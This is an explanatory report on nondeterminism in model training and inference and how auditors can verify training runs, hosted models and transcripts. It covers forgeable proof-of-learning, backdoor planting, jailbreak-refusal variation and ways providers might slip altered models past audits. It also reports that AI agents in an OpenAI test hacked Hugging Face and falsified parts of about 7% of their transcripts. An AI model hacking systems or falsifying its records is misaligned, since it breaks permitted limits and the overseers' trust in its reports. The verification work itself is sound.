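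Adding gradients across GPUs is another long sum. In NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, the order of addition depends on the number of GPUs and how they are connected. Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on a single device and got a total that differed from NCCL's by about one part in 100 billion.

The number of GPUs can also change which documents are in each batch. Ordinary data-loading software gives each GPU its own share of the files and its own random-number generator, so a run on 16 GPUs may group documents differently than a run on 8. The effect can be mistaken for a rounding difference. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a chess model that follows instructions in ordinary language, reports slightly different loss curves from runs with the same seeds on local machines and university servers. The suspected cause is a difference in data-loading order. The benchmark scores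 stayed consistent.

Different GPUs can also produce different random numbers from the same seed. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used PyTorch to generate lists of random numbers from the same seed on five types of NVIDIA GPU. The lists were identical up to a length of 40,960, but when they generated lists of 40,961 numbers, the one from an older GPU, the T40, differed from the others. Many models use such lists for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

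### How quickly two runs drift apart

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started three training runs of a one-billion-parameter model with the same seed, code, starting weights and type of GPU, but without deterministic mode. The weights of any two runs differed by about 2.5 millionths of their overall size after one step, and by about 2% after 100 steps. Runs on the same machine drifted apart about as fast as runs on different machines. Chang and colleagues suspect that the backward pass of attention causes the differences, but their test does not isolate it.

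They also repeated a complete public training run of 69,369 steps from its original seed, on different hardware and software. The distance between the two runs' final weights was 1.34 times the size of the weights. For two runs with different seeds it was 1.42 times, about what one would expect from two unrelated sets of weights (√2 ≈ 1.41). The runs with the same seed therefore ended 94% as far apart as the runs with different seeds.

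Earlier work on image classifiers had found the same pattern. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), repeated training on a CPU gave identical predictions once the researchers had removed all deliberate randomness, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps and many predictions differed. The size of the first difference hardly matters. Chang and colleagues recount an experiment from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) in which changing a single bit of one starting weight in otherwise deterministic training made the final results vary about as much as any other source of randomness did.

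Removing only some sources of nondeterminism does little to make training runs match, because any source that remains is enough to make them diverge. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhuang and colleagues, who found that removing nondeterminism from one component of the software or hardware did not reduce the overall variation.

### The same weights or an equally good model

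A developer who calls a training recipe reproducible may mean that it yields the same weights, or only that it yields an equally good model. The weights will not match without special software. An equally good model is much more likely, at least for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Pretraining quality is usually measured by the loss on text held out from training. After the first 10,000 steps, the losses of Chang and colleagues' two same-seed reruns stayed within about 0.011 of the average for the three public runs. The public runs, which had different seeds, differed from that average by up to 0.008. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports variation of a similar size for a smaller model with 300 million parameters. Its loss varied across seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.008, whether the seeds controlled the starting weights,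 the data order or both.

Two models with the same loss can still behave differently on individual prompts. Chang and colleagues gave all their models the same safety training, then sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models. After correcting for sampling noise, a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

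| What the two models share | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety training in a different order | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| The same recipe and seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 | 0.819 |
| The same recipe, with different seeds | 0.814 | 0.851 |

Rerunning training with the same seed effectively produced a new model each time. On the jailbreak prompts, reusing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap in agreement between a new seed and the same run. On the harmless prompts, models trained with the same seed agreed with each other less than models trained with different seeds did.

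Changing hardware added little to this variation between runs. On the jailbreak prompts, the two reruns, which used the same type of hardware, had a correlation of 0.851. The first rerun and the original, which used different hardware, had a correlation of 0.839, and the difference could be chance. On harmless prompts, the gap was larger, with correlations of 0.839 between the reruns and 0.793 between the first rerun and the original. But the second rerun, also on different hardware from the original, had a correlation of 0.825 with it. Three runs are too few to tell whether the hardware was responsible for the gaps.

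A safety evaluation of one model is therefore weak evidence about which prompts a retrained copy will refuse, even if the developer reuses the seed. The average refusal rate is more stable, but it still varies more between retrained copies than between repeated tests of the same weights. Across 25 training datasets, one model's average rate of non-refusal was typically 3.4 percentage points from the average for its recipe, counting differences in both pretraining and safety training. In the earlier example of 876 harmful requests, rounding alone moved a refusal rate by about half a percentage point.

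Older studies of image classifiers also found that hardware and software could cause nearly as much variation as seeds. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), a network trained 50 times from one seed had a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2 points. The standard deviations of accuracy and loss were 74% to 87% as large as with different seeds. The paper attributes that share of the standard deviation to GPU arithmetic, but only variances can be divided into shares this way, and GPU arithmetic accounts for 55% to 76% of the variance.

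Accuracy on a single class can vary much more than overall accuracy. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* reports that the largest differences Pham and colleagues found from hardware and software alone were 2.9% in overall accuracy and 52.4% in accuracy for one class of images.

Some runs stay much closer together. Srivastava and colleagues found that the weights of models trained on different GPU types were 1.1 units apart, compared with 133 for models trained on the same data in a different order. Their runs may have diverged less than those of Chang and colleagues because they used much smaller models and deterministic algorithms. A short fine-tuning run also gives errors less time to grow.

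### Reinforcement learning with two sets of probabilities

After pretraining, many developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the training software raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers and lowers it for those in the worse ones.

Developers usually run this process with two programs. A fast inference engine, such as vLLM, generates the answers, and a separate trainer computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but, as *QaRL* (2026) notes, they often use different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The method assumes that the answers were sampled from the trainer's own probabilities, which is then only approximately true.

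*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether this mismatch harms training. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine that matches the trainer's probabilities bit for bit by using the same model code and batch-invariant kernels. In one experiment, two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B were trained on maths with the same settings, one using VeXact and the other vLLM. The vLLM copy improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its reward on a separate maths test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact copy kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a test reward of 0.534.

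Training a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, also failed with vLLM. When the trainer recomputed the probabilities of the sampled tokens, the reward eventually collapsed to almost zero. When the trainer used vLLM's probabilities instead, the reward fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed at about 0.93. The trainer's and vLLM's probabilities differed little on average, but for a few tokens one was nearly three times the other.

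In the first ten steps of another run with vLLM, the updates changed the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens in the wrong direction, making tokens from good answers less probable or tokens from bad answers more probable. This happened to none of the tokens with VeXact. Because the inference engine was the only difference, this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a training run.

### What fixed the mismatch

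One remedy is to use a more precise number format. Qi and colleagues tested this in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat, using 1,460 maths questions. They chose questions that a small model already answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, so that a sound training method should bring its accuracy close to 100%.

| Method | Best training accuracy in VeRL | Best training accuracy in Oat | Outcome |
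|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction | 73% | 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, correction for each token | 82% | 88% | Collapsed |

A correction for each whole answer kept BF16 training stable, but the model learned slowly and reached only 95%. Switching both the trainer and the inference engine to FP16 gave 99% with no loss of speed, and reduced the mismatch over whole answers by a factor of about 24. Keeping the trainer in BF16 and running only the inference engine in FP32 also prevented a collapse, but made inference nearly three times slower.

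FP16 helped by making the two programs agree more closely. It did not improve the original model's maths, as scores before training were about the same in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Qi and colleagues call BF16 the root cause, but the VeXact results suggest that rounding does little harm if both programs round in the same way. FP16 could overflow in very large models.

The same uncorrected method peaked 11 points higher in one framework than in the other. When Qi and colleagues repeated their comparison in FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Published rankings of such algorithms may therefore partly reflect how well each one tolerates the mismatch in its developers' software.

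Another remedy leaves the mismatch in place and corrects for it. Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

k = p / q

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and q is the inference engine's. If the engine gave a token 50% and the trainer gives it 40%, the token counts for 0.8. Occasionally q is tiny and k becomes enormous, so that a few tokens dominate the update. Developers therefore usually cap k or leave out the extreme tokens, which makes the correction less exact.

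Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why a fixed cap works unevenly. They write the ratio as

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where ε measures how far apart the two programs are, on a scale that hardly depends on the model's confidence. With ε = 0.5, a token with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 1.006 and a token with p = 0.2 gets 1.52. A fixed cap therefore falls mostly on tokens the model was unsure about, even when the disagreement is no larger than elsewhere. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident. It gave the best average score on five maths benchmarks for all three models they tested.

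All three were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The mismatch is worse in these models because a tiny rounding difference can change which experts process a token. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a remedy in which the software records which experts the inference engine chose and makes the trainer use the same ones.

The inference engine may also be using old weights, because many systems let it keep generating answers while the trainer updates the model. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separated the two effects in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The numerical difference stayed roughly constant during training, while the effect of old weights grew with every update. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles for 40 steps, once with an FP8 engine and once with an engine that kept the initial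 weights throughout. The table gives the final test accuracy. The model began at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with an up-to-date BF16 engine.

| Correction | FP8 engine | Engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling (capped) | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering subtracts the part of the update that the mismatch would produce even if every possible next token were equally good. It was enough to handle FP8 rounding, but not old weights. The test had only 64 puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little. The ordinary BF16 engine caused no visible problems here, but 40 steps may be too few to reveal them, since the decline in the larger VeXact experiment began after step 280.

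Li and colleagues also list causes of mismatch unrelated to arithmetic. For example, the engine may report probabilities computed before it applied its sampling settings, or the trainer may split the finished text into different tokens. A developer should rule these out before attributing a mismatch to the hardware.

### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

Outsiders may also want to check that a developer trained a model as claimed. A company that pays someone else to train a model can't easily tell whether the trainer skipped steps to save money or added data that creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

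In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals along with a record of the data, and a verifier repeats some of the steps between saved copies. The verifier's hardware may round differently, so the weights it computes only have to lie within a set distance of the trainer's.

According to Srivastava and colleagues, later work by Thudi, Fang and others showed that a dishonest trainer could forge such proofs. Because of the tolerance, a forger only needs a series of saved weights in which repeating each step gives a result close enough to the next saved copy, and doesn't have to reproduce the claimed training. Tightening the tolerance would make forgery harder, but would also reject more honest trainers whose GPUs round differently. Even a working test of this kind could miss a backdoor, because a few training documents can be enough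 to plant one.

### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues removed the tolerance for runs that use one GPU at a time. In their method, the trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails to remove the difference between two GPUs' results when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 1.2349999 and 1.2350001 are almost equal, but to three digits they become 1.23 and 1.24. The trainer therefore keeps a log of whether each number near a boundary was rounded up or down. An auditor repeats the training on another GPU and copies the trainer's choice wherever the log shows that a borderline number was rounded the other way. Both end up with the same bits, so they can compare hashes. If the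 hashes differ, the two parties search for the first step where they disagree, much as in refereed delegation.

The method produced identical weights on three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
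| Trainer's time per step | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time per step | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Rounding choices the auditor had to copy per step | about 25 | about 21 |

Almost all of the log goes unused, but the trainer can't know in advance which entries an auditor will need. At 96 MB per step, the log for the full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would take up roughly 7.5 TB, while the model's weights take up less than 100 MB.

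A dishonest trainer could falsify the log, but would gain much less freedom than under proof-of-learning, because the auditor still uses the agreed data and settings and copies the trainer's choice only for a few borderline numbers. Srivastava and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could plant a chosen backdoor this way, but they leave a full analysis to later work. They also don't cover training on several GPUs at once, which all large models need.

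### Open-1B

In September 2026 Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters whose training anyone can recheck bit for bit. The team trained it on 400 billion tokens of public web pages, code and scientific text, using 48 H100s in six machines. The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of computing. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps.

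All the arithmetic goes through RepOps, but the team had to solve two more problems before one device could repeat the work of 48.

The first was the data, which Open-1B's software arranges into one numbered sequence of fixed-length pieces of text. The sequence depends only on the seed and the list of files. The software then assigns the pieces to the GPUs in rotation. With 48 GPUs, piece 60 goes to GPU 12, and with 8 GPUs it goes to GPU 4, but it is used in the same training step either way.

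The second was adding up the gradients. The team replaced NCCL's sums with their own, which always follow the same order. Each GPU first adds the gradients from its own share of the batch. Within a machine, the software adds the eight GPUs' totals from first to last. Across the six machines it adds them in pairs:

((m₁ + m₂) + (m₃ + m₄)) + (m₅ + m₆)

Open-1B needed a fixed rule even for taking an average, because CPUs divide directly while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal, and the last bit of the result can differ. Open-1B always multiplies by a reciprocal computed in advance.

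To check a step, an auditor's computer loads the earlier weights and does the 48 GPUs' shares of the work one after another. It adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights and compares their hash with the published one. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and after each restart the developers compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before the interruption.

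### What reproducibility cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software's speed with standard PyTorch's on the same model and data. Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training achieved.

| | Standard PyTorch (BF16) | Reproducible, BF16 | Reproducible, 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, 8 GPUs | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| Tokens per second, 48 GPUs | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |
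| Times slower than PyTorch, 8 GPUs | – | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Times slower than PyTorch, 48 GPUs | – | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Utilization, 8 GPUs | 40.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Utilization, 48 GPUs | 26.6% | 3.0% | 5.1% |

The gap narrows on 48 GPUs mainly because PyTorch loses more of its speed to the slow network between the machines. The figures exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing on, as in the real run, Open-1B processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch.

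The team used 8-bit integers (int8) for most of the matrix multiplications because reproducible BF16 would have been even slower. This choice seems to have made the model somewhat worse. By the end of training, its loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the same model trained in BF16 with PyTorch, which means it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability, on a geometric average. Changing the seed moves the loss by only about 0.01 in the smaller models described above, so seed variation doesn't explain the gap.

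The comparison changed both the number format and the order of addition, so it can't strictly separate their effects. But the number format almost certainly caused the worse result, because 8-bit integers are much coarser than BF16, while fixing the order of addition only selects one of many equally good roundings. The reproducibility requirement contributed indirectly by making the better format too slow.

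Open-1B also scores lower than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, with 50.1 against 61.5 on ten benchmarks. Most of the difference is probably because OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens.

### What a replay proves

A matching hash shows that the published data and code, applied to the earlier weights, produce exactly the later weights. The check allows no numerical tolerance that a forger could exploit, so if the developer had added an undisclosed document to that step, the hash would not match.

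A replay does not directly show how the model behaves. The published data could itself contain bias or a planted backdoor, and nobody can read 400 billion tokens. Knowing exactly what went into the model helps an auditor look for such problems, but the auditor still has to test the model to learn what it does. A replay also does not show that this was the only run. A developer could train with several seeds and publish the model it liked best, and Chang and colleagues found that such models can differ in which prompts they refuse. The replay covers only pretraining, so any later fine-tuning would need its own record.

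Each check covers only the steps that the auditor repeats. If a developer tampered with the weights at a single step and trained honestly from there, every other step would still match. An auditor who checked a random tenth of the steps would have a 10% chance of finding the altered step.

At the speed Open-1B reached on one machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to check a typical step and about 2.4 years to check the whole run. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor who picks a step between two checkpoints presumably has to repeat every step since the earlier one as well. Dividing the run at its checkpoints gives about 810 pieces, most of which would take an H100 about a day and a consumer GPU or laptop longer.

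Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to certify different steps until together they have covered the whole run. Their report shows that such an audit is possible but doesn't give the number of steps that outsiders have certified.

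## What a third-party auditor can check

Rerunning training steps can show how a developer made a model. Most outside audits begin later, with a finished model and a claim about it, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. An auditor may want to check whether the tested model is the one the developer says it is, whether a published transcript came from that model, and whether the reported refusal rate is correct.

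### Identity, transcripts and rates

An auditor who holds the weights can check their identity by comparing hashes. This is harder when the model runs on a provider's computers, because the auditor sees only its answers. The provider might be running a compressed version to save money, or might have misconfigured the correct one. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, compared other companies' services with a reference version of the model. According to *DiFR*, some matched it only 61% to 72% on coarse statistics about how the model used tools. Compression and configuration errors affect many answers, so an auditor can look for them statistically without reproducing any answer exactly.

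Exact recomputation is most useful for checking a single transcript. At temperature 1, a model can produce many different texts from one prompt, so an auditor who resubmits the prompt and gets another answer learns almost nothing about whether the transcript is genuine. To test it, the auditor must repeat the original calculation with the same weights, settings and random seed. If the bits match, the model does produce that text from that prompt. A match within a tolerance is weaker evidence, though often good enough. Neither kind of match shows how many other runs the developer made before choosing this one.

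An auditor can check a reported rate, such as a refusal rate, without recomputing the original results. The auditor runs a new sample and sees whether the two rates agree within their margins of error. If the rates disagree, the auditor needs the developer's records to find out why, because the developer may have excluded some runs or scored unclear answers differently.

| Question | With API access | With the weights | With the developer's logs |
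|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the claimed model? | Test whether the answers change over time or between services | Compare hashes of the file | See which weights the servers loaded, if the logs record it |
| Did this transcript come from it? | Resubmit the prompt (weak evidence) | Recompute the token choices, given the seed and settings | Find the original record, though testing it still takes the weights |
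| Is the rate right? | Run a new sample | Run a new sample on any suitable hardware | Recount the original runs and check the scoring |

### The access that evaluators have had

Developers largely decide what outsiders can see. Several have let outside groups test models before release, but Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organisation, points out that they did so voluntarily. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, lists eleven model evaluations from 2025 and 2026 on a web page, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Eight were partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

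OpenAI gave METR (2026) API access to two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and to the model's raw chain of thought for an evaluation in June 2026. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. API access was enough to measure success rates, but not to hash the weights or recompute a transcript.

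Government institutes have published assessments of open-weight models, which outsiders can check by downloading the same weights and repeating the tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, the standards agency it belongs to. But weights are sometimes released later than the model. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the model's release date as 16 July and said that the weights were due by 27 July. Until the weights were out, outsiders would have depended on a hosted service.

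Access to logs is rarer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe six days at OpenAI's offices studying how AI agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, relying heavily on AI agents to read them. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers, so they could not check that model's transcripts by recomputing them. This mattered because the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

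METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts and interview staff, The Decoder reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information than in earlier evaluations. Other reviews still rely on written answers. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an Anthropic risk report that relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see.

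### Recomputing token choices with DiFR

*DiFR*, from November 2025, describes a way to check a provider's text without identical hardware. The auditor needs the weights, the sampling settings and, at temperatures above 0, the seed.

1. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's answer together into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits for every position in one pass. Each prediction starts from the provider's own text, so one changed token does not throw off all the later comparisons. Reading a finished text this way is also three to five times faster than generating it.
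2. At each position, the auditor works out which token the trusted copy would have chosen.
3. If it is the provider's token, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score measures how far the provider's token fell behind, with a cap on extreme values.
4. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from runs known to be honest.

For the second step, the auditor has to repeat the provider's random draw. vLLM and most other modern serving programs draw a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total:

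zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number for token i. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly its softmax probability of being selected. If both sides generate the random numbers the same way from the same seed, only differences in the logits can change which token is selected.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the auditor computes these totals:

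| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the provider chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| blue | 4.60 | 0.69 | 5.29 | 0.01 |
| green | 3.00 | 0.80 | 3.80 | 1.50 |

A provider that chose "blue" is probably honest, because switching GPUs often changes a gap by more than 0.01. "Green" is much harder to explain by rounding. At temperature 0 the formula doesn't depend on the random numbers, so the auditor can check a service's answers without knowing any seed, but this check doesn't cover answers at other temperatures.

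A single suspicious token proves little, so an auditor has to gather evidence over many tokens. Honest providers and auditors chose the same token more than 98% of the time, but a slightly altered model often matched at more than 95% of positions.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models in the study. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen batch of text from the altered set-up scores higher than one from an honest set-up. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two perfectly. The 8-bit cache changes how the server stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens.

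| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

An auditor can detect 4-bit weights almost every time from 300 tokens, about a page of text. The auditor needs more tokens if they may wrongly flag no more than 1% of honest batches. Under that limit, detection becomes perfect by 1,000 tokens for 4-bit weights and by 10,000 for the 8-bit cache, while the temperature change remains undetectable.

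The check can be much more sensitive if the provider cooperates. In the same study's second method, the provider saves a compressed copy of the model's internal numbers for some tokens, and the auditor recomputes the numbers and compares them. These numbers differ slightly even where the chosen tokens are the same, so every token supplies evidence. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights, and about 16 were enough to detect the 8-bit cache. But a match shows only that the claimed model processed the text, not that the model wrote it, so the auditor still has to check the token choices in a disputed transcript.

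### Where to set the tolerance

An auditor who knows nothing about a provider's hardware has to allow for every honest set-up the provider might be using. The study's scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B show how much tolerance this can require. In the study, the auditor used vLLM on one H200.

| Provider's set-up | Honest? | Average score | Score exceeded by 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM on an H200 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
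| vLLM on four A100s | Yes | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| vLLM on an A100 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Hugging Face Transformers on an H200 | Yes | 0.06 | 2.26 |
| 8-bit cache on an H200 | No | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights on an H200 | No | 0.05 | 1.35 |

If the auditor avoids accusing the honest Transformers user by accepting averages up to 0.06, both altered set-ups also pass. If the auditor accepts only averages near zero, the honest provider with a single A100 fails.

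It can also help to measure the share of tokens that the auditor's own sampling settings would have ruled out completely, which the averages leave out. These made up 1.1% of the tokens with 4-bit weights but only 0.2% with Transformers. The study still excludes Transformers from its main group of honest set-ups, because its deviations are about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. It leaves users to decide whether to accept a difference of that size.

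The problem is much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B. With each of the honest set-ups, at least 99% of its tokens scored 0.00 to two decimal places, while 1% of the tokens from the 4-bit version scored above 1.04. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which probably explains its larger deviations. Most frontier models are of this type, so auditing them may be harder than Llama's results suggest.

Even when a test has a low false-alarm rate, a large share of the providers it flags can be honest. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 providers, ten of which are secretly serving 4-bit models. A test that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 20 providers, half of them honest. Checking more text reduces errors from chance but not errors from hardware differences. An honest provider whose A100 rounds differently from the auditor's H200 will keep getting a higher score, however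 many tokens the auditor checks.

Knowing the provider's set-up removes most of this difficulty. When the auditor used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest changes in the study. Cankaya measured how much less an auditor can detect when replaying an A100's work on an H100. Changing the 4-bit format had an effect about 27 times as large as the difference between the chips, and changing the attention software had one about 10 times as large, but the effect of changing the batch size could not be distinguished from the difference between the chips.

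*DiFR*'s methods work only for someone who can run the weights, which rules out most outside audits of closed models. Two papers propose ways around this. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends requests like any other user and later asks the company for a proof about some of them. The proof covers a statistic that measures how far the company's answers were from what the claimed model would compute. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, to repeat selected blocks of the calculation and compare the numbers. Both methods allow small numerical differences, so someone still has to decide how large a difference is too large.

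### Exact recomputation from five recorded facts

Cankaya argues that auditors can do without a tolerance if the provider keeps the right records. Unless a kernel uses atomic additions, the provider needs to record only five things:

- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the number format that the servers use
- how the work is divided among GPUs, both for reading prompts and for generating text
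- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change while a service is running, and recording the batch size adds one whole number per step. If a server processes some prompts while it generates text for others, it also has to record the length and status of each request. These records determine only the arithmetic, so the auditor also needs the temperature, seed and other sampling settings to reproduce the text.

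The provider can store a hash of the last layer's activations at the end of a long text, instead of storing all the model's activations. Those last activations depend on nearly everything the model computed before them. The auditor recomputes them and compares hashes.

An auditor with the same chip can check a result by rerunning the work, and a closely related chip may also be enough. In Cankaya's tests with a 1,134-token prompt, two versions of the H100 and an H200 gave identical bits, while the A100, A40 and L40S each gave different ones.

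Auditors without the right chip can use Cankaya's emulator, which reproduces the truncation inside the tensor cores, the order in which each kernel adds numbers, and the GPU's approximate functions. For the exponential function, Cankaya built a 4-gigabyte table of the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input.

The table compares the emulator with real GPUs running Qwen 3 4B. A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

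| Part of the model | GPUs | Numbers compared | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward block, 8,000 tokens | A100, H100, L40 | About 373 million on each GPU | 0 |
| One attention block, 4,000 tokens | A100 | About 71 million | 0 |
| All 36 layers, 32 and 250 tokens | A100 | Not given | 0 |

The feed-forward block also matched on an L40S, at up to 4,000 tokens.

The results for the separate blocks come from CUTLASS, a kernel library whose source code NVIDIA publishes. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which the emulator can also match if it knows which kernel cuBLAS chose. It did not match cuBLAS on the H100 for very short texts. At 100 tokens, cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel that Cankaya had not worked out, and 37.9% of the outputs of one multiplication differed.

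This is strong evidence that exact recomputation is possible, but it covers a limited range of systems. The emulator handles only NVIDIA chips and dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Nobody has yet shown an exact emulation of a mixture-of-experts model, although such models gave identical bits in repeated runs on real GPUs, and Cankaya found no operation in one of them that the emulator lacks. The complete pass used a 4-billion-parameter model and at most 250 tokens, and the work does not cover training.

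Hawkeye, which Badash and colleagues published in March 2026, emulates only matrix multiplications. It matched every bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices and in multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. It covers FP16, BF16 and 8-bit floating-point numbers. Badash and colleagues leave attention and complete models to future work, so an auditor could use Hawkeye to settle a dispute about one multiplication, but not to check a transcript.

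An exact match also confirms the provider's records, because a wrong entry for the chip or software would usually change the bits. With batch-invariant kernels, the provider doesn't need to record the batch size, but an auditor can't confirm it from the output either. Cankaya notes that if an agreement between countries limited how many requests a server may process at once, it could require kernels whose results depend on the batch size.

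### How many records to check

An auditor can't recompute everything a large service produces, but a random sample may be enough. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a provider misreports one record in a thousand (p = 0.001) and the auditor checks 3,200 records at random (k = 3,200), the probability of missing every misreported record is (1 − p)ᵏ = 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.04. The auditor therefore has about a 96% chance of detecting the misreporting.

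| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 3,200 | Almost 100% | 96% | 27% |
| 32,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 96% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a service with a billion records needs no larger sample than one with a million. But the auditor must draw at random from a complete list. Cankaya's 3,200 records are 50 batches of 64 requests, and they count as 3,200 separate checks only if false records don't tend to cluster in the same batches. Drawing requests individually avoids that assumption.

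The formula also assumes that a check never gives the wrong answer, and exact recomputation has its greatest advantage on this point. If 0.1% of 3,200 records are false, there are about three false records. A tolerance-based check that wrongly flagged 1% of honest records would add about 32 false alarms, and the auditor would have to separate the three real cases from them.

Sampling can show that false records are rare, but it can't establish that a particular record is genuine. If one transcript in a million is fabricated, 3,200 random checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. When a safety claim depends on one transcript, the auditor has to recompute that transcript.

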